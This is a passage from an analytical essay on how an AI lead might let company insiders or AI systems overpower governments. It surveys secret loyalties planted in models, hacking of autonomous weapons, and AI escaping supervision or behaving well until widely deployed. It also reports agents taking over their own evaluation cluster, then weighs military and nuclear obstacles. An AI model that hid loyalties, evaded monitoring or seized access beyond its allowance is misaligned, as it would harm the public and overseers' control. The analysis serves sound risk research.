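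Private armies take a long time to raise, and they are hard to hide because any of the many people involved may talk. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove both difficulties. One company's AI might do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If robots also did the manufacturing, there would be no workers to blow the whistle. A rough estimate they cite puts the cost of running a humanoid robot at $18 an hour, falling below $1 once production grows. However, robots that match people at every manual task would require much more progress.

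Even so, they think an executive who secretly built an army from scratch would run a greater risk than one who built an industrial empire first. In their scenario, a company automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work. It openly earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials.

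The plotters have much less to hide in this version. Anyone can see the factories, and the only secret is what their owner would do if challenged. Until the owner orders the factories to make weapons, a whistleblower could reveal only an intention, which would be hard to prove. After that, the plotters have to finish the weapons and use them before the government reacts, so their success depends on how quickly a civilian factory can start making weapons.

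Davidson and colleagues expect opposition to be slow because antitrust cases often take years, American law permits monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively, and a chief executive can hide economic power in subsidiaries and allied firms. That may well be true of a government worried about competition, but one that believed it faced a coup would presumably try something other than a lawsuit first.

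Pimpale expects the weapons to be ones people already foresee, because AI should reach foreseen technologies, such as those we might otherwise have in 20 to 50 years, before it reaches anything nobody has imagined. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before they existed. Anyone seeking domination would also have reason to use the first weapon that is good enough, since waiting for a better one might let competitors catch up.

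The plotters would need different resources for different weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which a company could hardly acquire unnoticed, and biological weapons need a laboratory. Drones need factories and a steady supply of parts, so suppliers would have to take part, though they might believe they were selling to an ordinary robotics business.

Most such weapons have to stay secret until they are ready, but a threat of mass destruction works without secrecy. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman listed mutually assured destruction with biological weapons among the ways an AI might take over. But such a threat might only deter an attack. It would not make civil servants or soldiers obey, so it is closer to what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage than to a decisive one.

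Cotra thinks a company that kept its best AI to itself could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military. Such weapons would also threaten most other countries' forces. Whether they would give the company a global advantage depends on whether they could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

### Loyalties hidden in the state's own forces

Insiders could also let the state build a robot army and secretly make it loyal to themselves. The robots would pass their tests and serve normally until the insiders gave the order.

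Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests even in situations nobody had planned for. In 2025, putting such a loyalty into a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and coworkers would probably have noticed. It becomes much easier once AI does the research, because a chief executive could tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal too, until one of them controlled weapons, and no other person would have to know.

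If the AI that designs the army's robots is already compromised, the army could inspect each robot carefully and still be too late. Buying from several contractors might not help, because if one company's AI is far ahead, they may all have to use it to stay competitive, and it could pass its loyalty on to each of their products. If inspectors would catch this loyalty, the AI might instead plant a subtle bug for later use.

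Nobody knows whether auditors would find a well-hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The teams that could see the training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Auditors would need deep access, which a company might refuse, citing security or trade secrets. They would also need good AI of their own, but the scenario assumes that the company's is better.

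The plotters need few materials of their own for this, because the government buys the robots. But they need a lot of unwitting help from procurement officials, contractors, testers and the commanders who decide where to station the robots. The government must also already have replaced enough of its soldiers with robots, and a company cannot make that decision for it. Davidson and colleagues expect rivalry between the United States and China to push militaries to automate, perhaps hastily.

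Exposure would be disastrous for the plotters if it came before they ordered the machines to act, provided the army could do without the machines for long enough to replace them. After the order, exposure might not matter, because the machines would already hold the capital and would keep following the plotters' commands even once everyone knew who was giving them. This is probably the clearest way for a covert capability to become a public one. The advantage would be domestic at first, and would then extend as far as the captured forces could reach.

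### Hacking

Hackers could take over the same machines from outside. Davidson and colleagues say that armies are already vulnerable to cyberattack but do not yet have enough autonomous weapons for hacking alone to produce a coup.

Attackers would have to reach many systems at about the same time. A company with hacking AI far better than everyone else's might find many weaknesses at once. The weapons might also share weaknesses, especially if the same company's AI designed most of them in a rush and reused software across them. Attackers could disable some machines and use the others, or break into military communications and make the coup look as if it had already succeeded, so they would not need to control every system.

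AI agents have already broken into real systems. Christiano describes how agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. In the introduction to the published lectures, the interviewer Rob Wiblin says the agents followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. A commercial computing cluster is presumably a much easier target than an army's weapons, so the case is better evidence that agents are skilled and persistent than that they could seize a country.

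Defenders can use AI too. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If AI progress continues at its 2026 pace, a government might be able to use an open-weight model to find many of the flaws an attacker would use. In an intelligence explosion, a model half a year behind could be too far behind to help.

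Hacking a state's weapons requires the fewest physical resources of any route. Pimpale notes that cyberweapons need only a computer. The company needs no outside help, except that a state must already have deployed the weapons. But hacking depends heavily on secrecy, even after the attack begins, because defenders who find the flaw can fix it, disconnect the machines or cut the power. The attackers might have only hours or days to turn their control into something more durable. Because networks cross borders, they could attack several countries' forces at once, but they would have to keep control of all of them.

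### Persuasion and political strategy

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 without any AI. Elected leaders have also taken power by dismantling the limits on their office one at a time. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help with both by planning campaigns, targeting disinformation, finding legal loopholes, and working out which allies to recruit.

Most of this benefits people who already hold office. Unlike a president, a company's chief executive cannot appoint judges or declare an emergency, so he would need to partner with a politician or general, or win an election himself.

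A company has one advantage over a politician, because officials may be asking its AI for advice. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, most military personnel use the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and cannot be stopped. The company that made the adviser could send the same message without hacking it.

Davidson and colleagues also mention "superpersuasion", AI so convincing that people would hand over control of the government, but they leave it out of their main analysis and make no claim about how plausible it is. Without it, persuasion depends heavily on people outside the plot. Officers, legislators or voters have to do what the plotters want, knowingly or not, and elections are held on a fixed schedule however fast the AI is.

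Ordinary campaigning works in the open, but fake advice and disinformation work much less well once people know who is behind them. An advantage in persuasion is mainly domestic, since persuading one country's generals or voters gives no control over another's.

### Wealth and purchased influence

About half of the world's output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Davidson and colleagues suggest that once AI can do nearly all of that work better, a similar share might pay for AI instead. A company with a monopoly could then grow faster than the rest of the country until it owned most of the country's resources and in effect became its government. It might do this without using violence or breaking any law. Davidson and colleagues also leave this path out of their main analysis.

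The political spending of today's AI industry is tiny by comparison. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to a campaign group for the AI industry. A company with trillions in revenue could spend a thousand times as much, and it would still be a small fraction of its revenue. However, donations of that size would attract attention, and a politician who takes the money can still vote against the donor's interests.

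A company might do better to seek the help of a foreign state. Shulman's list includes offering technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. Such a country could provide the company's insiders with territory and an army that their own government does not control. The country's leaders would have to take part knowingly, and they could betray the insiders.

A company can build wealth without secrecy, because customers, banks and courts take part openly and most of them gain from it. But a fortune consists largely of claims that a state enforces and can stop enforcing. Wealth also builds up slowly, even in the extreme cases of Sytsma's simulations. Money alone therefore looks more like a way to pay for the other routes than a way to overpower a government.

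### Dependence on the leader's AI

Cotra worries that everyone might need the leader's AI for protection, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Auditors may come to need AI to detect AI-run fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI. If one company were far enough ahead, the police and the armed forces would have to rely on its AI.

If that AI answers to the chief executive, the result would be like a government run entirely by foreign double agents, in Cotra's comparison. This is partly the secret-loyalty route again, but it also explains why the state would let such systems in. A company could also exploit the government's dependence without deception, by openly threatening to withdraw its AI. The government would then have to give way or face everyone else's AI without protection. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI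 Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, too, indicated that not using AI would carry risks when other people, companies and nations do use it.

This matters a great deal for exposure. Officials could know exactly whom the AI obeys and still be unable to dismiss it.

The argument depends on there being an attacker whom only the leader's AI can stop, and it is not obvious who that would be. Against a foreign power with somewhat weaker AI, the second-best company's models might work just as well as the leader's. So the attacker would have to be the leading company itself, or someone who had stolen its model, unless attacking is much easier than defending. The dependence Cotra has in mind requires a much larger lead than any company is known to have had in 2026.

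A government might also take over the company first. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. But nationalisation would end the dependence only if the AI obeyed its new owners, and a model trained to be loyal to the old ones might not.

The plotters would not need weapons factories for this, but the government would have to knowingly buy their AI on a large scale. The advantage would at first be domestic, but it could become global if other countries had to buy the same AI.

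### AI acting alone and AI under orders

In Toronto on 10 November 2026, in the second of his three public Hinton Lectures, Christiano described the advantages that AI systems would have in a conflict with humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He was discussing a takeover by AI systems, not by a chief executive. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while nobody, including the president of the United States, can stop them.

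His list is still much the same as the one for human plotters, except in how the AI would get robots. BetaKit reports that he expects it to commandeer them and other infrastructure, so it would not have to build everything itself. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, people in the street might not know whether they were seeing an out-of-control AI or a government or technology company abusing AI.

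Human plotters would have some advantages over an AI acting alone. An AI would have to escape its supervisors' control and acquire money, computers and allies, which executives already have. Executives can also sign contracts, meet ministers and switch off the monitoring that might catch a disobedient model. They could exploit the confusion that Christiano describes, for instance by passing off their first moves as a malfunction. If the police came to the data centres, the executives could tell the public that the government was seizing a private company's AI for its own ends.

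On the other hand, police can arrest human plotters, but not a program with copies in several countries. The plotters also have to live in the world they take over, so threats of retaliation should work better on them than on an AI that doesn't care. They also need the AI to obey them. In the introduction to Christiano's lectures, Wiblin writes that no available method for stopping AI from cheating and deceiving people is reliable yet. A human power grab therefore needs nearly everything that an AI takeover needs, plus a reliable way to make the AI obey.

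Most plots would use more than one route. In another scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, the head of a national AI project asks his private AI adviser how to keep the Pentagon from misusing his technology. The adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy those systems because nothing else is as good, and eventually combat robots surround the White House. The military's dependence on his technology gets the systems into the armed forces, and their secret loyalty puts that force under his control. Plotters have reason to combine routes because wealth and dependence don't provide soldiers, while the routes that do are the ones that early exposure could ruin.

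All the routes in the table also need the data centres to keep running. "Outsiders" are people who do not work for the company.

| Route | Material inputs | Outsiders who take part | Does it work only in secret? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Factories, robots, parts, sometimes rare materials | Suppliers, mostly unknowingly | Until the weapons are ready | Domestic; global only if they prevent nuclear retaliation |
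| Secret loyalties | Few; the state buys the machines | Officials, contractors and commanders, unknowingly | Until the order | Domestic, then as far as the captured forces reach |
| Hacking | Computers; autonomous weapons that the state has deployed | None has to help | Yes, often even during the attack | Domestic; possibly several states, but hard to hold |
| Persuasion and strategy | Access to officials and the public | Politicians, officers or voters, some knowingly | Partly | Domestic |
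| Wealth | A very large business | Customers, banks and courts, openly; perhaps a foreign state | No, but the state can confiscate it | Domestic; wider with foreign partners |
| Dependence | A lead so large that no other AI will do | The government, knowingly | No, while the lead lasts | Domestic; global if other states depend on it too |

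## Why might a lead convert poorly into physical control?

Most of the world's weapons still need somebody to load, aim and fire them. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) uses this fact to argue against the idea that AI could soon overthrow a government by force. Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He thinks an AI trying to seize power would have to take over existing arsenals, build its own, or induce armed forces to stand down, and that all three are much harder than people who worry about AI tend to assume.

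Steckler describes the obstacles a rogue AI would face. Some of them are smaller for human plotters, who have money, legal standing and people to help them. Others are just as hard for humans to overcome. For example, a tank without an internet connection is as hard for an executive to hack as for a rogue AI.

### An army that runs on people

The US armed forces have more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. They have thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate and guard most of this equipment and keep it off the internet. When Steckler was one of hundreds of junior commanders, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet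 and the power grid.

Drones are only a partial exception. Pilots steer most of the "AI-enabled" drones now in service, which use narrow software rather than the general-purpose models that AI companies sell. People also have to switch on the small ones and load the larger ones onto catapults. The armed forces would become vulnerable to a takeover by software only after replacing much of what they own with machines that do not exist yet.

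All this applies to a company's insiders too. They could bribe or persuade the crews, but anyone they approached could report them. A domestic advantage does require much less than defeating every army on Earth, and troops in Germany or Japan cannot quickly retake Washington. But those troops would remain armed and out of the plotters' reach, so they might still reverse the coup later.

The best reply is that armed forces are adopting AI faster than Steckler's account suggests. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI, reached 1.7 million users in about six months, and those users built 100,000 AI agents, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). In the war with Iran, the US military used AI to sort intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026)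 expects AI agents to take on work from logistics to offensive hacking over the next few years. Competition could push armies to rely on AI even more. An article in Small Wars Journal predicts that in a war between two militaries with AGI, the side that slows down to let humans intervene will lose.

But using a chatbot to draft reports does not give it control of weapons. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) treat AI as central to American warfighting, yet they warn in War on the Rocks that adoption will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the Pentagon builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure. The platform's user numbers show that the armed forces can spread office software quickly, but they are weak evidence of how soon software will control weapons.

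A corrupted AI adviser of the kind Davidson and colleagues imagine could still mislead commanders for some hours without controlling any weapons, unless the commanders telephoned one another or sent someone to look.

Another weak point in commanding an army from a data centre is the reliance on communication links. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons, as The Cipher Brief points out. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. That gives armies a reason to run models on the machines themselves. Plotters could not easily send new orders to a machine that works offline, so a secret loyalty would need a trigger that the machine could recognise on its own. But the government would also find it harder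 to correct or switch off such a machine remotely.

Getting armed forces to stand down takes fewer machines than other ways of gaining physical control. The plotters might threaten or persuade leaders into giving the order, or gain control of something so dangerous that nobody dares to fight, such as the nuclear arsenal. Old technology gives the arsenal some protection, since US nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Human insiders would find persuasion easier than a rogue AI would, because they can meet a president or a general in person. Whether the lower ranks would obey a stand-down order depends on people rather than equipment.

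### Eight barriers to military AI

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, published a longer study by the same author in August 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler interviewed defence officials, Ukrainian soldiers, people in the defence industry and academics about what slows the military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the test case. He notes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test.

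A more serious example is Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds of drones. Most were a model that cost about $100,000 apiece and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget of its own, the armed services made it use their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

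The study sorts such problems into eight barriers and examines which ones a total war with an equal adversary would remove. The last column of this table instead applies the barriers to a company that secretly builds its own force.

| Barrier | Example | Would total war remove it? | Would it hinder a company's own force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object recognition works about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Partly | Yes, though better AI would help most here |
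| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone that some units left at home | Yes, after early setbacks | Hardly |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Mostly | Hardly |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Mostly | Only if politicians find out |
| Industry | Batteries and rare earths come from China | Not the hardest parts | Yes |
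| Testing | The Navy tested an unmanned helicopter for six years after its first flight | Partly | Yes, because tests are hard to hide |
| Integration | Units need training, launch equipment and shared radio frequencies | Slowly | Less, because the force is small and new |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Partly | Hardly |

Steckler wrote both the essay and the study, so they are not independent opinions. Ruzic (2026) reaches a similar view in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* by comparing how different countries buy military AI, and finds that America's gap is institutional, not technological. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a more general reason, which is that commercial AI succeeds in orderly institutional settings that war may not provide.

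These findings are strong evidence against a takeover that has to happen soon and relies on the state's own machines. If the armed forces need a decade to replace their crewed equipment, robots with secret loyalties cannot carry out a coup next year. But culture, bureaucracy and oversight hinder a company much less if it builds a small force from scratch and does not care about the rules.

Slow adoption also hurts the defenders. The Cipher Brief calls a model lead of a few months militarily meaningless because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. That is reassuring when two armies face each other, because both adopt AI slowly. But a company attacking its own government could use its best AI for hacking or planning as soon as training finished, while the government might take months to deploy a rival company's model in its defence.

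Another reply is that the plotters could wait. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes an AI that behaves well until people have deployed it everywhere and rely on it for most work. Slow procurement would only postpone the danger. An AI might accept that delay more easily than a group of executives could. While executives wait, rivals can catch up, boards can dismiss them, and accomplices can change their minds or retire. The public leads of 2026 lasted weeks or months, so a human plot that depends on being ahead cannot easily wait ten years for the army to buy robots.

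### Do the obstacles compound?

Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable. He argues from what he calls "compounding unlikelihood": a takeover needs many unlikely things to go right, so the whole plan is much less likely to succeed than any one of its parts.

Suppose a plan has to overcome five obstacles and has an even chance with each. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Now suppose success mostly depends on one breakthrough, such as AI that can do any engineer's job, which has an even chance of arriving. The plotters have a 90% chance at each obstacle with the breakthrough and a 10% chance without it. The overall chance of overcoming any single obstacle is still 50%, but the chance of overcoming all five is now 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5, or about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

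Steckler's own study suggests that a single frightening event could weaken many of the obstacles at once. If a total war with an equal adversary began tomorrow, he expects that political resistance would collapse almost immediately and bureaucracy would speed up. He also expects that commanders would abandon old habits once they saw the consequences, and that testing would accelerate, as it did in Ukraine. A government that believed a rival was about to win the AI race might react in much the same way, even without a war.

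The industrial barriers would remain. The United States cannot quickly produce its own batteries, rare earth minerals and basic chips, and Ukraine has spent years trying to stop depending on Chinese drone parts. A different breakthrough, in cheap and capable robots, might weaken several of these barriers at once, but the robots would also need batteries and chips.

So the eight barriers behave more like two groups, one that fear can remove and one that only better manufacturing can remove. A plan that has to get past two obstacles is much more likely to succeed than one that has to get past eight. The grouping can also support the sceptics' case, because if neither the crisis nor the breakthrough comes, nearly all the barriers remain.

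The calculation also changes if the plotters have several ways to win. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk lean heavily on the assumption that a powerful AI could take over very easily in many different ways. Multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle on one path understates the danger if there are many other paths. Three independent paths with a 3% chance each would give an overall chance of success of about 9%. But a plotter who fails on the first path will probably be exposed and lose the chance to try the other two.

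For a secret plot, the delay these obstacles cause may matter more than the chance that they stop it. A superintelligence might be certain to solve the battery problem and still need two years to open the mines and factories. The plotters could work on several problems at once, so the conversion would take as long as the slowest one. Steckler writes that the world will become more alert to AI risks while these physical problems remain.

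Christiano disagrees about the timing. He told an audience in Toronto that systems six to twelve months away might be so much more capable than today's that they would overpower human institutions if they tried. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could, though he admits that nobody has a model for such a number. A date that early is hard to reconcile with the current state of military equipment unless AI can win mostly through computers and people, or can build weapons far faster than anyone does now.

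### How fast could a company arm itself?

Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, and Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler's Carnegie study. The United States has so far been unable to produce drones on that scale. The US Army's SkyFoundry programme aims for millions within two or three years, but it may miss that target, as the Replicator programme missed its own.

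Ukraine's example is hard for an American company to copy. A Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of American wages. Ukraine and Russia also use cheap Chinese parts, which the United States restricts in its weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive" for this reason. Plotters might avoid the restriction by posing as a maker of drones for the American civilian market, where Chinese products have a 90% share. But their weapons would then depend on shipments that customs officers could stop and a foreign government might notice.

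The study's most promising American success would also encourage a plotter. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a small firm that may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler does not know how many the firm can make. Still, a leading AI company could easily afford $30 million, and fifteen people would be a small conspiracy. Taking a capital city would presumably require far fewer drones than Ukraine uses to hold a front of many hundreds of miles.

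Drones also need pilots, unless AI can replace them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers there say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Drones can't yet operate fully autonomously on the battlefield, but partial autonomy is cheap. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each, and AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Replacing pilots is probably the part of the problem that a company with superhuman AI could solve most easily, though it would still have to fit good enough software onto a small, cheap machine with a small battery.

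Humanoid robots are much less advanced, and nobody could use the current ones to put down a riot or run a weapons factory. Tesla's Optimus was only in early production in November 2026, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026). A humanoid robot did run a half-marathon in Beijing almost seven minutes faster than the human record, but it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a human support crew behind it in case something broke, according to *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026).

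How soon robots would matter depends on how quickly production grows. Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 robots a year. If output doubled every year, it would reach a million a year after nearly seven years. If robots helped build more robots and output doubled every three months, the same growth would take about 20 months. Even in the faster case, the public would have well over a year to notice the factories.

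The plotters might not have to build their own robots. Researchers at RAND warn that a single software update could put millions of civilian robots in the service of an AI-enabled adversary. The company that supplies the robots' software would be best placed to send that update. Robots built for warehouses or kitchens could block roads, damage equipment or hold people prisoner, though most would need weapons to defeat soldiers. The danger will grow as more robots come into use, and nobody would have to hide their spread, because it depends on customers buying them for ordinary reasons.

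*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that a country under AI control would be most vulnerable to outside attack while it was building its robots. A company would be even more vulnerable, because its own government could send inspectors to close the factory.

#### Targets without missiles

In the war with Iran, software could process targets much faster than US forces hit them with munitions. AI raised the number of targets that the American military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and a version that included Claude raised it to 5,000. But US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, which is about a fifteenth of what the software could process.

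O'Brien, in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now*, writes that the United States used up vital munitions that will take many years to replace, and that early boasts about AI being decisive turned out to be nonsense. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. The guests on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* discussed why computing power "still can't blow anything up on its own".

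*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Iran war. It argues that the war exposed an obsolete American military, not the limits of AI, and that enormous drone forces run by AI in large data centres will soon replace today's improvised drone warfare, favouring major powers over smaller rivals. That may be right, but it applies to a power that has both the data centres and the drones. An AI company has only the data centres, and the Iran war suggests that these are worth little without military forces.

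### What a brilliant designer still has to test and buy

A perfect design would not remove the need for experiments. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that some systems, including living organisms, battles and elections, are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict, so it would eventually have to try things in the real world, which is slow and prone to error. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, similarly objects to AI safety writers comparing the world to a chessboard. We can be sure that the better chess player will win without knowing how, but acting in the physical world also requires someone to move materials.

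Testing a weapon can take many years. Lockheed won the contract for the THAAD missile defence system in 1992 and began testing in 1995, but after years of failures the first system entered service only in 2008. The company blamed the failures on rushed development and poor quality control. During the Second World War, the United States began producing B-29 bombers before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

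Cheap weapons can be fielded faster. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, his side stops using it. AI could shorten the process further by simulating most of the trials. But Ukraine learns quickly because it uses its weapons in battle every day. A secret army has no battlefield to learn on, and flying hundreds of armed drones over a test range would attract attention, so the coup itself would be the first real trial of the whole system. Plotters must therefore choose between testing their weapons properly and keeping them hidden.

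Materials are another limit. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine nations have built a bomb. Enriched uranium and precision machinery did not spread as the knowledge did. Energy is also a constraint. A start-up that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that shipbuilders compete with data centres for the same Caterpillar engines, which the data centres use in their generators.

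However, AI could be used to look for weapons that don't require a large industrial base. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that AI will contribute most to insecurity through research that finds cheaper and more lethal ways to cause catastrophic damage, rather than through its use inside weapons. Weapons found this way might still do little to make people obey.

AI might also make existing weapons much cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks it could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of the price goes to office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite the direction it is facing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. At two rocket companies Pimpale examined, research and development made up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%.

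In those accounts, materials, bought components, technicians and factory engineers make up 31–51% of the cost. If AI did all the research and administration for free, rockets would therefore be two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would have to cut the remaining costs by another 70–80%. Pimpale points out that suppliers' prices also include a lot of office work and that defence products carry extra paperwork, which AI could also cut. A tenfold saving is possible on these figures, but only if AI transforms the whole supply chain and not just the company at the end of it.

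The order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as how powerful they are. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that AI will make software provably secure before it greatly expands manufacturing, because factories are harder to develop than programs. Very fast progress could shorten every step without changing the order. If so, a government might be able to protect its computers before a company could mass-produce weapons, provided the government had access to AI good enough to write the secure software.

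### Would a global advantage have to defeat nuclear weapons?

Even an unbeatable army of drones would not give its owner control of the world, because nuclear-armed states that lost to it could still destroy the owner's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. First, the state's military capability has to advance extremely fast, since otherwise other states would develop their own superintelligence or interfere in time. Second, the advance has to undermine nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation.

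Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics, or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and let the winner decide everyone else's fate. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

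According to Pimpale, a disarming strike would require the attacker to do six things at once: keep the victim from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack, destroy every missile submarine, destroy the mobile launchers that Russia and China can scatter across the countryside, hit every hardened silo almost directly, shoot down whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has prevented such a strike.

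#### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In clear weather, satellites with lasers might detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, even stationary ones. Neither kind could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to take over, and these still need better autonomy. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers, which are easy to destroy once located. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "transparent ocean" and AI that locates every mobile launcher, but only as possibilities.

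The attacker has very little room for error, because one submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. Suppose the victim has ten submarines at sea. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. With 99% for each, the chance rises to 90%, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing many cities. In practice these chances aren't independent, since an excellent detection system would find most of the submarines and a single flaw might make it miss several. But an attacker that has never tried its system in war can't know whether it has such a flaw.

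Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles, and Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the side with the missiles. In his example of how this could reverse, the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he expects AI to cut costs only about tenfold, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

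Pimpale's case therefore shows more convincingly that deterrence could weaken than that anyone could safely ignore it. The case also concerns a superpower in the mid-2030s. The plan calls for fleets of satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A company could not hide such a programme from foreign governments, which would have years to add missiles or sabotage it. Plotters who wanted a global advantage would almost certainly need to take over a major state first and use its armed forces, its budget and the time available to it.

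### Would a government use nuclear weapons at home?

A government would try warrants, power cuts, soldiers and conventional bombs before it considered using a nuclear warhead on a company among its own citizens. By the time all of these had failed, the plotters might have copied their AI to computers in several other places.

AI Prospects describes a nuclear attack that would not kill people directly, in which high-altitude explosions off a country's coast would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres. It discusses this as an option in a war between states, where the attacker gambles that its adversary will not escalate. A government that did this to its own country would also wreck hospitals, telephones and power stations, and perhaps the equipment it needed to arrest the plotters. The government might still consider this if it believed the alternative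 was permanent dictatorship or extinction, but executives planning a coup could reasonably bet that it would hesitate long enough for them to succeed.

If a government would not use its nuclear weapons at home, a company could gain a complete domestic advantage with weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear. Cyberweapons and drones might be enough to take the capital even if they had no effect on foreign arsenals. Katzke and Futerman, like Amadori and colleagues, expect a superintelligence that gives a state an advantage abroad to give its controllers unprecedented power at home. But power at home does not imply an advantage abroad, and the ability to take over at home might come many years before that advantage.

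Capturing a nuclear-armed state would also make it riskier for other countries to help its citizens. French troops could restore Gabon's president in the 1960s because the plotters had no way to hurt France. Foreign governments trying to reverse a coup in Washington would face thousands of warheads, if the officers in charge of them obeyed the new rulers. The threat of nuclear retaliation could therefore protect a company's insiders at home, even though it also keeps them from ruling the world.

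## Would whoever holds the lead still need many people to cooperate?

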